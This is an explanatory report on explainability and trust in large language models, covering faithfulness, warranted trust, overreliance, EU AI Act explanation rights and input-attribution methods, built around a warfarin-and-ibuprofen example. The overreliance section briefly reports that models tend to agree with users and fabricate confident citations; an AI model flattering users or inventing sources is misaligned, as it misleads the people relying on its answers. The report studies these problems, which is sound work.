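# Explainability and Trust in Large Language Models for Text, Search and Multimodal Systems

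## What it means to explain and to trust a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of writing to continue a text one fragment at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Explainability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a system produced a given output. Researchers usually justify this work by appealing to trust, meaning a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have consequences. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes the common concerns that people cannot see how these models arrive at their output and that some of it is convincing but false, an error researchers call hallucination.

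Most of the older explainability methods were developed for predictive models, which return a label, number or score from a fixed set of possible outputs. The standard example is a classifier that marks film reviews as positive or negative. Explanations of language models have to cover different things, because these models write free text, often from documents that a search engine has supplied, and many can also take photographs as input.

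### A question about two medicines

A user photographs the label on a box of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks, "Is ibuprofen safe with this?" The system processes the photograph, searches a collection of patient leaflets, adds the few most relevant to the model's prompt and answers "no", citing one leaflet. Answering from retrieved documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The answer is right because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding.

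"Why did the model say no?" is at least five different questions, and a good answer to one does little to answer the others.

- Which words in the prompt mattered? If the user had typed the name of a harmless vitamin, the answer ought to change. A model that answers "no" to every question about mixing medicines would have looked just as good here.
- Why did that leaflet rank first? The search component may have matched the drug names, or it may have favoured a long leaflet that mentions everything.
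- Did the model use the leaflet it cited? The warning about warfarin and ibuprofen is common enough that the model could have picked it up in training and attached a citation afterwards.
- Did the model read the label? The word "warfarin" appears only in the photograph. Caution is a likely reply to a question about combining drugs even when the label is a blur.
- How sure is the model? The word "no" looks the same on the screen whether the model gave it a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

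### From one label to a whole answer

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x for everything in the input (question, leaflets, and the photograph converted into numbers) and y for an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The probability of the answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens written before position t. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding rule then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. The system appends that token to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer.

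The network itself is usually a Transformer, and its central operation is self-attention. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. Stacking these for all tokens into matrices Q, K and V gives, in the notation of Atakishiyev and colleagues,

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)V$$

where d_q is the length of a query. The product of one token's query with another token's key measures how well they match, softmax turns the matches into weights, and the token's new representation is the weighted sum of the values. In a model that writes text, each position can draw only on itself and what precedes it. It is tempting to read the weights off as an explanation ("the model attended to *warfarin*"), and people have done so, but a Transformer stacks many such layers and a large weight in one of them need not decide the output.

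For the film-review classifier, "Why positive?" means "why positive rather than negative?", so the person asking doesn't need to state the alternative. A language model has far more possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token answer is one of about 10⁹⁴ possible strings. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but a great many are sensible, such as "No, avoid it", "Ask your pharmacist first" and "Paracetamol is usually the better choice". The person asking therefore has to specify the contrast. Asking why the model said "no" rather than "yes" is different from asking why it warned about bleeding rather than stomach upset, and the two choices may have quite different causes.

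The product formula also has less obvious consequences. Every token after "No" depends on "No", so a sentence that reads as the reason for the verdict may be a result of it. The probability of giving the same advice is also split among different wordings. Suppose the model would begin with "No" with probability 0.6, "Avoid" with 0.2 and "Don't" with 0.1. The advice against ibuprofen then has a probability of about 0.9, though no single opening has more than 0.6. If the decoding rule samples at random, chance is also part of the explanation for why the model produced a particular text.

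Researchers can simplify the problem by having the language model choose among fixed labels, as with earlier classifiers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates the main forms of explanation with fact-checking, where the output to explain is a verdict on a claim. Using fixed labels makes experiments cleaner, but it leaves open whether a method that explains a verdict can also explain a paragraph.

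| System | What needs explaining in a predictive model | What needs explaining in a language model | The new difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | One label or score, such as "positive" | A whole passage | No fixed set of alternatives; each token depends on the earlier ones |
| Retrieval | A document's place in a ranked list | An answer written from several documents, with citations | Ranking, use of the documents and citation can each go wrong separately |
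| Multimodal (images, audio or video as well as text) | The class of an image, such as "cat" | An answer that draws on image, question and general knowledge | The right answer can come about without the image |

*Report on the Workshop on Explainability in Information Retrieval (WExIR) at SIGIR 2025* (Heuss, Chen and colleagues, 2025) records participants' view that moving from ranked lists to AI summaries reduced transparency in some applications. A summary leaves out the lower-ranked results that a list would show, so the user can't easily notice when sources disagree.

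### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

In this report, an explanation is information given to a person about why a model produced an output. Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing and understandable it seems to a person. Utility is how much it helps a person reach a goal, such as catching an error.

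Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an invented example that separates faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. A system highlights words in its input and presents them as the words that mattered. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights are unfaithful because they have no connection with the model's computation, and they look plausible only when the output is correct. Yet they are extremely useful, because a user who rejects any answer with highlighted punctuation will catch every mistake. An experimenter who measured only how well people did with this system would conclude that its explanations were excellent.

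The reverse also happens. Suppose a careful analysis of the warfarin answer found that "no" came from the phrase "safe with" and hardly at all from either drug. That explanation could be faithful, even though most readers would consider the phrase a poor reason for medical advice. It would be useful because it would reveal that weakness.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that answer questions about images, warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. "Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and warfarin slows clotting" is accurate pharmacology and a good argument, whether or not the model used it to reach its answer.

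This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they would not need the explanations. A panel of pharmacists who approve an explanation have measured its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, on the ground that plausibility amounts to persuasion, whether or not the model is right. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an explanation nobody can follow is useless, but it is a fair warning about what to optimise for. The terms are also used inconsistently. Heuss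 and colleagues describe plausibility as usefulness to the user, which merges two of the three qualities.

How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Nobody has a record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests lean on three assumptions:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
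- A model reasons alike on similar inputs when its outputs are similar. An explanation that jumps after a trivial change to the input is therefore suspect.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deleting the parts with the highest scores should therefore change the output.

All of these assumptions are shaky, and the paper does not endorse the assumption of independence. The warfarin case shows why. Neither drug name is alarming alone; the danger lies in the combination, which a separate score for each word cannot represent. The paper also argues that an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs. Asking whether an explanation is completely faithful is therefore not useful, because the answer is always no. The paper proposes measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, but leaves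 others to work out how much is enough for a given purpose.

### Vulnerability, contracts and warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) starts from a definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. When B is a machine, vulnerability means that the person thinks a bad outcome is possible and would mind if it happened. The warfarin user is vulnerable in this sense, because a wrong "yes" could put her in hospital. A pharmacist who already knows the answer and types the same question out of curiosity risks nothing, so her good opinion of the system is not trust under this definition.

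The requirement rules out a good deal of research. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues reviewed ERASER, a collection of datasets for testing explanations of language models. For each dataset, they roughly judged whether a person would need more than a few minutes' reading to do the task unaided and whether an error would hurt anyone. Only two or three of the datasets met both criteria.

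The paper also argues that people trust a system to do something specific, which it calls a contract. The warfarin user's contract might be that the answer will warn against any combination the official leaflet warns against. Even "trust that the model is correct" is more specific than it sounds. Suppose a two-way classifier is right half the time, no better than chance, and an explanation reveals that it is usually right about one group of cases and usually wrong about the rest. Its accuracy has not changed, but a user now knows she can depend on it for that group.

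Contracts are harder to define for a general chatbot than for a credit-scoring tool, because the same chatbot answers questions about drugs, tax and poetry, usually with no statement of what users can hold it to on each subject.

On this account, trustworthiness is a system's capacity to keep the contract, and trust is a person's attitude. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, so that degrading the model's ability to keep the contract would reduce the user's trust. The paper's example of unwarranted trust is trust based on an attractive interface. Rich companies tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so the two go together, but a user who trusts a model because of its interface will still trust it after the model gets worse. Trust in an excellent system can therefore be unwarranted, though it does no harm while the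 system stays excellent.

The definition also suggests an experiment. Researchers can measure people's trust in a model, secretly make the model worse or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. This works only if people have some way to notice that the model has changed, and the warfarin user has little chance to. She asks once, takes the advice, and may never learn whether it was correct. She sees only the answer, its citation and any explanation that comes with it. If these look equally good when the model is wrong, her trust cannot track the model's quality.

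Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses, or a model that has passed a test resembling its real work. Intrinsic trust comes from the decision process, when the user understands how the system really reached its output and that process matches her idea of how such decisions should be made. Their example is a doctor who cites studies. The patient need not understand the studies, as long as they are respectable and the doctor reports them accurately. A user may trust a model that cites a leaflet for the same reason, so it matters whether the model actually used the leaflet. An explanation must be faithful to support intrinsic trust, because a plausible account of some other process gives the user no grounds for trusting the system. Explanations can also be useful when they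 lower trust. If a user learns that the system misread the label and therefore ignores its answer, her distrust is warranted.

This account is broadly in line with the wider literature. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, also bases trust on trustworthiness and recommends that a user's trust match what the system can do.

### From trust to reliance

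Reliance is what a person does with the output, such as taking the ibuprofen or deciding not to. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust because the two can change independently. People who are short of time, for example, follow a system they half doubt. Over-reliance here mainly means following the system when it is wrong. Ignoring the system when it is right is also harmful, and people who have seen an algorithm err may later refuse good advice from it.

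Ibrahim and colleagues argue that LLM text invites over-reliance in ways that a score alone does not. Confident phrasing, tidy structure and citations are signs of expertise, but models produce them for true and false statements alike. Models also tend to agree with users, who are therefore most likely to miss an error when it confirms what they already thought. A single answer can also contain both correct and incorrect statements. Professionals can over-rely on LLMs too. The paper recounts a case in which lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that an LLM had made up.

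The same paper draws on 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and finds that the number of incidents involving over-reliance has grown as AI has spread. The count is only a rough guide because it covers all kinds of AI, three language models did the labelling, and public reports are a poor sample of what goes wrong. Only experiments with users can show whether a given explanation raises or lowers over-reliance.

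### Explanation is one requirement among several

The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which Jacovi and colleagues use as a source of contracts, have seven headings. Explainability falls under transparency, while accuracy, reliability and resistance to attack fall under technical robustness and safety. The other five headings cover privacy, fairness, human oversight, accountability, and effects on society and the environment.

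So a model can be well explained and still untrustworthy. Even if all five questions about the warfarin answer had complete and faithful replies, the system might still keep the photograph, with the patient's name and address on the label, and pass it to an advertiser. It might read English labels well and Polish ones badly. A slightly different phrasing might turn "no" into "yes". The leaflet might be ten years out of date, and a faithful explanation would then trace the answer to a bad source. An explanation can help someone discover some of these faults, but fixing them is separate work. A few, such as passing the photograph to an advertiser, would not show up in any explanation of why the model wrote "no".

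### Who asks, and what they can see

People want explanations for different reasons. A user wants to know whether to act on an answer, a developer wants to find the fault behind a bad one, and an auditor wants evidence that a system meets a standard across many cases. Explanations also matter to people affected by someone else's use of the system, such as an applicant whose loan a bank refused. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, stresses that these people need explanations to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions.

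How much people can learn about a model depends on their access to it. Outsiders can use many of the strongest models only through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a prompt and returns text while the model stays on the company's computers. Some APIs also return token probabilities. API access is enough for perturbation methods, which delete or replace parts of the input and record how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. They require the model's weights, the learned numbers inside the network, as does any study of its internal activity. Some companies publish their models' weights, which makes both kinds of analysis possible, but they often keep the training data private.

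Suppose the model in the warfarin system is available only through an API. The user sees the answer, the citation and her own photograph. She can rephrase her question and open the leaflet, but she cannot see the instructions the developer placed before her question or the leaflets the search did not select. The developer sees the full prompt and, if she runs the search herself, the ranking scores. She can send thousands of altered prompts, but she cannot look inside the model. The company that runs it may also replace it with a newer version, and her tests would then describe only the old one. An auditor without special powers has only the access of a paying customer. A person subject to someone else's decision may see only the letter announcing it.

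European law addresses part of this imbalance, in stages. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the provider's instructions for use must include what a deployer needs to construct an explanation. Article 86 itself, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives a right to the person affected by a decision. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one used for credit scoring or recruitment. Critical infrastructure systems are exempt. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can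 then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus", postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is outside that part, so on the face of the text it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were also postponed, so it is doubtful how much the right can do before December 2027. The warfarin user could not invoke it anyway, because no organisation took a decision about her.

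## Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Of the five questions about the warfarin answer, input attribution addresses which words in the prompt mattered. It scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, and software usually displays the scores as highlighting. Most of the methods come from work on classifiers. Applying them to language models requires deciding exactly which output to explain, and much of the difficulty lies in that decision.

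### Keeping the answer and changing the prompt

The basic procedure starts from the answer the model gave, here "No", and keeps it fixed. The researcher divides the prompt into units, which may be tokens, sentences or whole leaflets, then removes or replaces some of them and runs the model again. The model does not write a new answer on this second run. It only assigns a probability to the old one. For an answer of many tokens the usual score is the log-probability, which turns the product formula for the whole answer into a sum:

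$$F(x;y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Deleting smaller units of the prompt gives a more detailed attribution, but it can leave text that nobody would write, such as "ibuprofen" with a fragment missing. Deleting a whole leaflet leaves an ordinary prompt but doesn't show which sentence in the leaflet influenced the answer.

Write N for the set of all n units and v(S) for the answer's score when only the units in S remain. The simplest attribution, leave-one-out, is the drop in score when one unit goes missing:

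$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model for n units, and it gives misleading scores when units duplicate each other. Suppose the search component has fetched two passages, A and B, that both warn about bleeding. The probability of the answer "No" is 0.2 with neither passage, 0.8 with either one, and 0.9 with both. Leave-one-out gives each passage a score of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Someone reading those scores would conclude that neither passage had much effect, although together they raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

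Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. The idea is to add the units one at a time, in every possible order, and average the gain each unit brings at the moment it arrives:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Two passages have only two orders. If A arrives first, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. If it arrives second, it adds 0.1. The average is 0.35, B gets the same, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 0.7. (The same arithmetic can divide credit between a photograph and a question.)

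The leave-one-out scores are correct even though they add up to only 0.2. For a developer who wants to know what would happen if leaflet A were removed from the collection, the relevant score is 0.1. The 0.35 is a fair share of the credit, and no single deletion from the full prompt would change the probability by that amount. How important a passage was therefore depends on which of these two measures is meant.

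Shapley values can mislead too. Suppose instead that A says the tablets in the box are warfarin and B says never to combine warfarin with ibuprofen, so that neither passage helps without the other. The Shapley values come out exactly as before:

| Passages | Neither | One alone | Both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate each other | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.35 | −0.5 |
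| Need each other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.35 | +0.7 |

The last column is the interaction, v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for. Leave-one-out adds the whole interaction to each passage's own effect, and Shapley adds half. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that the scores from fourteen attribution methods are all weighted sums of independent effects and interactions. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) places many methods for scoring single inputs and interactions in a common framework. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same prompt and both describe the model's behaviour correctly.

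### Regression, gradients and relevance

Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every subset of units. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, and a thousand-token prompt has far too many to score, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, also works from a sample. It makes many copies of the prompt with random units missing, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a linear equation to the results:

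$$v(z)\approx w_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is missing, and copies that resemble the original prompt count for more in the fit. The fitted weights w_i are the attribution scores. The two duplicate passages give four versions of the prompt. If all four count equally, LIME gives each passage 0.35, the same as Shapley. As the version with both passages missing counts for less, the score falls towards 0.1, the leave-one-out result. Kernel SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, uses the same kind of regression but chooses how much each copy counts so that the coefficients are the Shapley values.

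All of this works through an API that returns probabilities for a chosen text. Researchers who have the model's weights can also use gradients. A plain gradient shares the weakness of leave-one-out: with both passages in place the score has almost levelled off, so the gradient may be small for both. Integrated gradients gets round this by starting from a blank baseline input x₀, moving in a straight line to the real input x, and adding up the gradient along the way:

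$$A_i=(x_i-x_{0,i})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, x consists of the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them), and f is the score to explain. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. In theory, the attributions of all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(x₀), a property called completeness.

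In practice, the attributions may not add up to the change in score. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. Along the path from x₀ to x, the model keeps switching sub-networks, and each switch makes the score jump by an amount the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps along the path, the median discrepancy was 47% of the score change. Freezing the choice of sub-networks cut it to 17%. The attributions were still informative. Deleting tokens in order of attribution beat a random order for 91% of the output tokens, and the size of the discrepancy had little relation to how well the ranking did.

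Layer-wise relevance propagation takes yet another route. It begins with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where a_i is the activity of neuron i and w_ij the weight of its connection to neuron j. If a neuron with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Attention does not fit this rule directly, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. AttnLRP, as *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes it, adds rules that conserve relevance through the softmax and through attention's matrix products. It needs one backward pass for every output token it explains.

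### What exactly is the output?

A classifier produces one label, so an attribution method produces one list of scores, but a language model makes a prediction at every token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a separate classification, so any attribution method for classifiers can apply to it. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt then has 200 lists of at least 1,000 scores each, and the lists get longer as the answer grows.

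Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all the preceding text can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive credit, most goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but only the second is useful to someone who wants to know where "noir" came from.

Nguyen also measured the effect on 120 questions with answers of up to 16 tokens, using integrated gradients. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the user's question 25%, the formatting tokens that mark turns in a chat 36%, and the developer's instructions 10%. Someone who read these shares as a measure of the prompt's influence would conclude that the question hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Excluding the model's own words also changed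 the ranking of the prompt tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same.

Explaining a whole answer requires combining the lists. The obvious method is to add up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens and attribute the total, but opposing effects can cancel out. A leaflet that makes "bleeding" more likely and "stomach" less likely may end up with a score near zero. It can be better to explain only the tokens that state the advice. Results also depend on whether scores use probabilities or log-probabilities. For the duplicate passages, each leave-one-out score is 14% of the total gain in probability and 8% of the total gain in log-probability. In Nguyen's experiment, rankings of prompt tokens based on the probability and on the log-probability of the same output token had a correlation of only 0.47.

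All these scores explain the model's exact wording. If removing a leaflet changes the answer from "No" to "Avoid combining them", the probability of "No" drops sharply even though the advice is the same. The alternative is to let the model write a new answer and measure how close it is in meaning to the old one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares the two approaches, using versions of LIME and SHAP with either log-probability or an automatic measure of textual similarity as the score. Explaining the meaning is closer to what the warfarin user cares about, and it works even when an API returns no probabilities. But it needs a second model to measure similarity, and that model may well fail to detect a missing "not".

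A contrastive question needs a different score again. To ask why the model wrote "No" rather than "Yes", one attributes the difference

$$\log p(\text{No}\mid x)-\log p(\text{Yes}\mid x)$$

The words "Is … safe" invite a yes-or-no reply, so they raise the probability of both answers and largely cancel out. The drug names should then stand out if they decided the answer. Yin and Neubig found in 2022, according to Nguyen, that contrastive attributions were easier to interpret than explanations of the chosen word alone. For a whole paragraph, the natural alternative changes one phrase ("stomach upset" instead of "bleeding") and keeps the text before it the same.

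### Long prompts and long answers

Leave-one-out on a prompt of 10,000 tokens requires 10,000 extra runs of the model. AttnLRP needs more computation as the answer gets longer, which is a serious problem for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens before reaching a conclusion. Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has aimed to reduce the computation these methods need.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which capture how inputs act together but take a lot of computation. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, HETA took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples. Splitting the input into overlapping windows cut this to 690 seconds but lowered a deletion-based faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

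*Tracing the Evidence* also describes FlashTrace, a method for answers with intermediate reasoning. It first attributes the answer to the reasoning tokens, then treats the important ones as new targets and attributes those, repeating until it has traced the influence back to the prompt. If a researcher instead holds the reasoning fixed and explains only the final "No", the prompt may seem almost irrelevant, because it influenced the answer through that reasoning.

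*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the reasoning and the answer together. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the tokens of interest replaced by an end-of-text marker, then passes the difference in log-probability back through the network. To do this, it uses the actual change between the two runs, Δoutput/Δinput, rather than the slope at one point, which an ordinary gradient uses. When two quantities that multiply each other have both changed, it splits the joint effect equally between them, as Shapley does with the two passages. The token scores add up to the measured difference, and their signs separate words that supported the response from words that counted against it. Scoring the whole response takes two forward runs and one backward pass, however many tokens it has.

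Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples with the model Qwen3-8B. One test deletes tokens in order of importance and measures how fast the response's score falls. DeltaTrace came first on 10 of 13 tasks, and FlashTrace came first on the other three, which required the model to look up several items at once. In tasks with key sentences planted among distracting text, DeltaTrace's top-ranked tokens recovered more of those sentences than FlashTrace's, by 6 to 24 percentage points. Deleting pieces of the prompt and measuring the effect directly did much worse than either method on most tasks. The developers ran these comparisons themselves on one fairly small model, and nobody has shown that the ranking holds for the largest systems.

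### Testing attributions by deletion

The standard tests of faithfulness for highlights also work by deletion. Comprehensiveness is how far the answer's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring tokens are masked. Sufficiency is how far it falls when everything except those k tokens is masked. Both are averages over a set K of values of k:

$$\mathrm{comp}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(a\mid x^{\text{mask }k})\big]$$

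$$\mathrm{suff}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\big[\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(a\mid x^{\text{keep }k})\big]$$

where a is the answer. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness, because removing them hurts, and low sufficiency, because keeping them is enough.

The duplicate passages are a problem for this test too. An explanation that correctly ranks A first looks poor until the test also masks B, because masking A alone only lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.8. The test also favours methods that resemble it. When k = 1 and leave-one-out uses the same mask as the test, the token with the highest leave-one-out score has the highest comprehensiveness by definition.

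A more basic objection is that deletion produces text unlike the model's training data. If the probability of "No" falls when "ibuprofen" is replaced with a blank, the model may have been relying on the word, or the broken sentence alone may have caused the drop. Gradient methods have the same problem, since the straight path in integrated gradients passes through embeddings that match no real word.

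Researchers have several replies, but none settles the matter. ReAGent, another method in *Tracing the Evidence*, keeps the prompt readable by replacing tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model. But replacing "ibuprofen" with "paracetamol" changes the question, so the score depends on which replacement the second model chose. Sun mentions a gentler version of the tests that perturbs a token's representation instead of removing the token. It also helps to compare the effect of deleting the highlighted tokens with that of deleting the same number at random, because random deletions also break the text. For retrieved documents, the best reply is probably to delete whole passages, because the system could easily have received a prompt with one leaflet fewer. ContextCite, a method for checking citations, works on sentences for much the same purpose.

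### Comparing highlights with what people mark

People can also mark the words they think justify an answer, and researchers can then count how many of these a method highlights. As the pharmacist example showed, this measures plausibility, which can conflict with faithfulness. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) compares the two measures and also tests whether highlights should mark single tokens.

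The study used two tasks: checking a claim against evidence and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Both depend on matching words across two texts, which separate token scores can't express. The study compared three forms of explanation: single tokens, pairs of tokens (one from each text), and pairs of longer phrases. It built each form using Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients separately. To find phrases, it linked tokens that interact strongly and used an algorithm to group the densely connected ones. It masked the same number of tokens for every form, since phrases would otherwise have an advantage from covering more text. The study made twelve comparisons, using two small models and two datasets.

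Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven of the twelve comparisons, and token pairs in the other five. Phrase pairs agreed better with human annotators. They also did best in nine comparisons on a test of utility, in which a second model used the highlights to predict the first model's output. Phrase pairs improved the second model's predictions by up to 7.9 points of F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. Sun and colleagues also rank phrase pairs first for sufficiency, though their formula and figure captions are inconsistent about whether a high or low score is better.

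A whole phrase reads well and looks like something a person would mark, but it includes words the model didn't need. The figures for agreement with humans need some caution because random highlights scored about as well. On the claim-checking task with BERT, single-token highlights matched the human annotations 57 to 61% of the time on the study's precision measure, while random tokens scored 63%. Phrase pairs reached 67 to 72%, compared with 67.5% for random phrases. Phrases had a clearer advantage when the study compared which phrases people had linked with each other. All of these results come from models that choose among three labels, so they provide little direct evidence about free text.

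### Planting the answer

Deletion tests and human annotators provide only indirect evidence of an answer's true source, but an experimenter can sometimes set up a test in which that source is known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, did this with false facts. They asked a model where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answered "Newport". Then they asked again with a passage that puts the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", the answer came from the passage, and a good explanation should highlight that passage. If it still answers "Newport", it relied on what it had learned in training.

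The study used four arrangements of passages: one false passage, one irrelevant passage, two conflicting false passages, and one false passage with one irrelevant one. It covered five open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and passages of about 40 to 700 tokens. It tested leave-one-out (which it calls feature ablation), integrated gradients, attention weights, and a new method called MechLight. A Transformer computes attention in parallel units called heads. MechLight finds the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer, and highlights the tokens that head attended to.

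The five highest scores removed at most a quarter of the uncertainty about which source the model used. With one false passage, where the model used either the passage or its memory, leave-one-out removed about 20% of the uncertainty, MechLight about 16%, and integrated gradients and attention only about 9%. When the task was to tell which of two passages the model had used, MechLight removed 25% and leave-one-out 18%.

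Integrated gradients did much better at the narrower task of finding the answer word when the model had copied its answer from a single passage. The method typically ranked that word about third among all the tokens, nearly as high as MechLight did. So a highlight on the right word in a leaflet is weak evidence that the model took its answer from the leaflet.

Every method got worse with longer passages, and every method was biased towards one position. With two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients favoured the later one, while attention and MechLight favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not change this. A developer who used only one of these methods might conclude that her model neglects the start of the prompt, when the method could be responsible. Sun and colleagues also looked at cases where the model had copied the answer but none of the top five highlights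 were on it. The highlights were often on punctuation, words like "The", names near the answer, or the question itself.

MechLight leads, but it receives both candidate answers and selects a different head depending on which one the model gave. The rival answer is known in advance in this experiment, but a user with an ordinary question seldom has one to supply. The design also depends on short answers with a single source, and it doesn't cover a leaflet that matches what the model had already learned, as in the warfarin case.

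### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already produces them. Jain and Wallace challenged their use as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights in text classifiers often had little correlation with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and that they could substitute very different weights without changing the prediction much. If two different sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to call either set the reason for that output.

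Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights inserted afterwards, one example at a time, are weak evidence of what a trained model would do. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from an explanation. Even when other weights could have produced the same output, the actual weights may still have contributed to it.

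The newer experiments support neither side completely. In the 2024 comparison, attention scored best on comprehensiveness for BERT's single-token highlights. In the test with planted facts, attention weights were close to useless for telling whether a model had used a passage. But MechLight's highlights are attention weights too. The plain attention method took a head from the last layer, while MechLight searched every layer for the head that did most to favour the answer. The choice of head seems to matter a good deal, although MechLight's extra information makes it hard to say how much. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that attention weights don't guarantee a causal account, and that later layers can cancel what a head contributed. To find out whether a head mattered, a researcher has to intervene on it and see whether the answer changes.

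## Explanations and reasoning that the model writes itself

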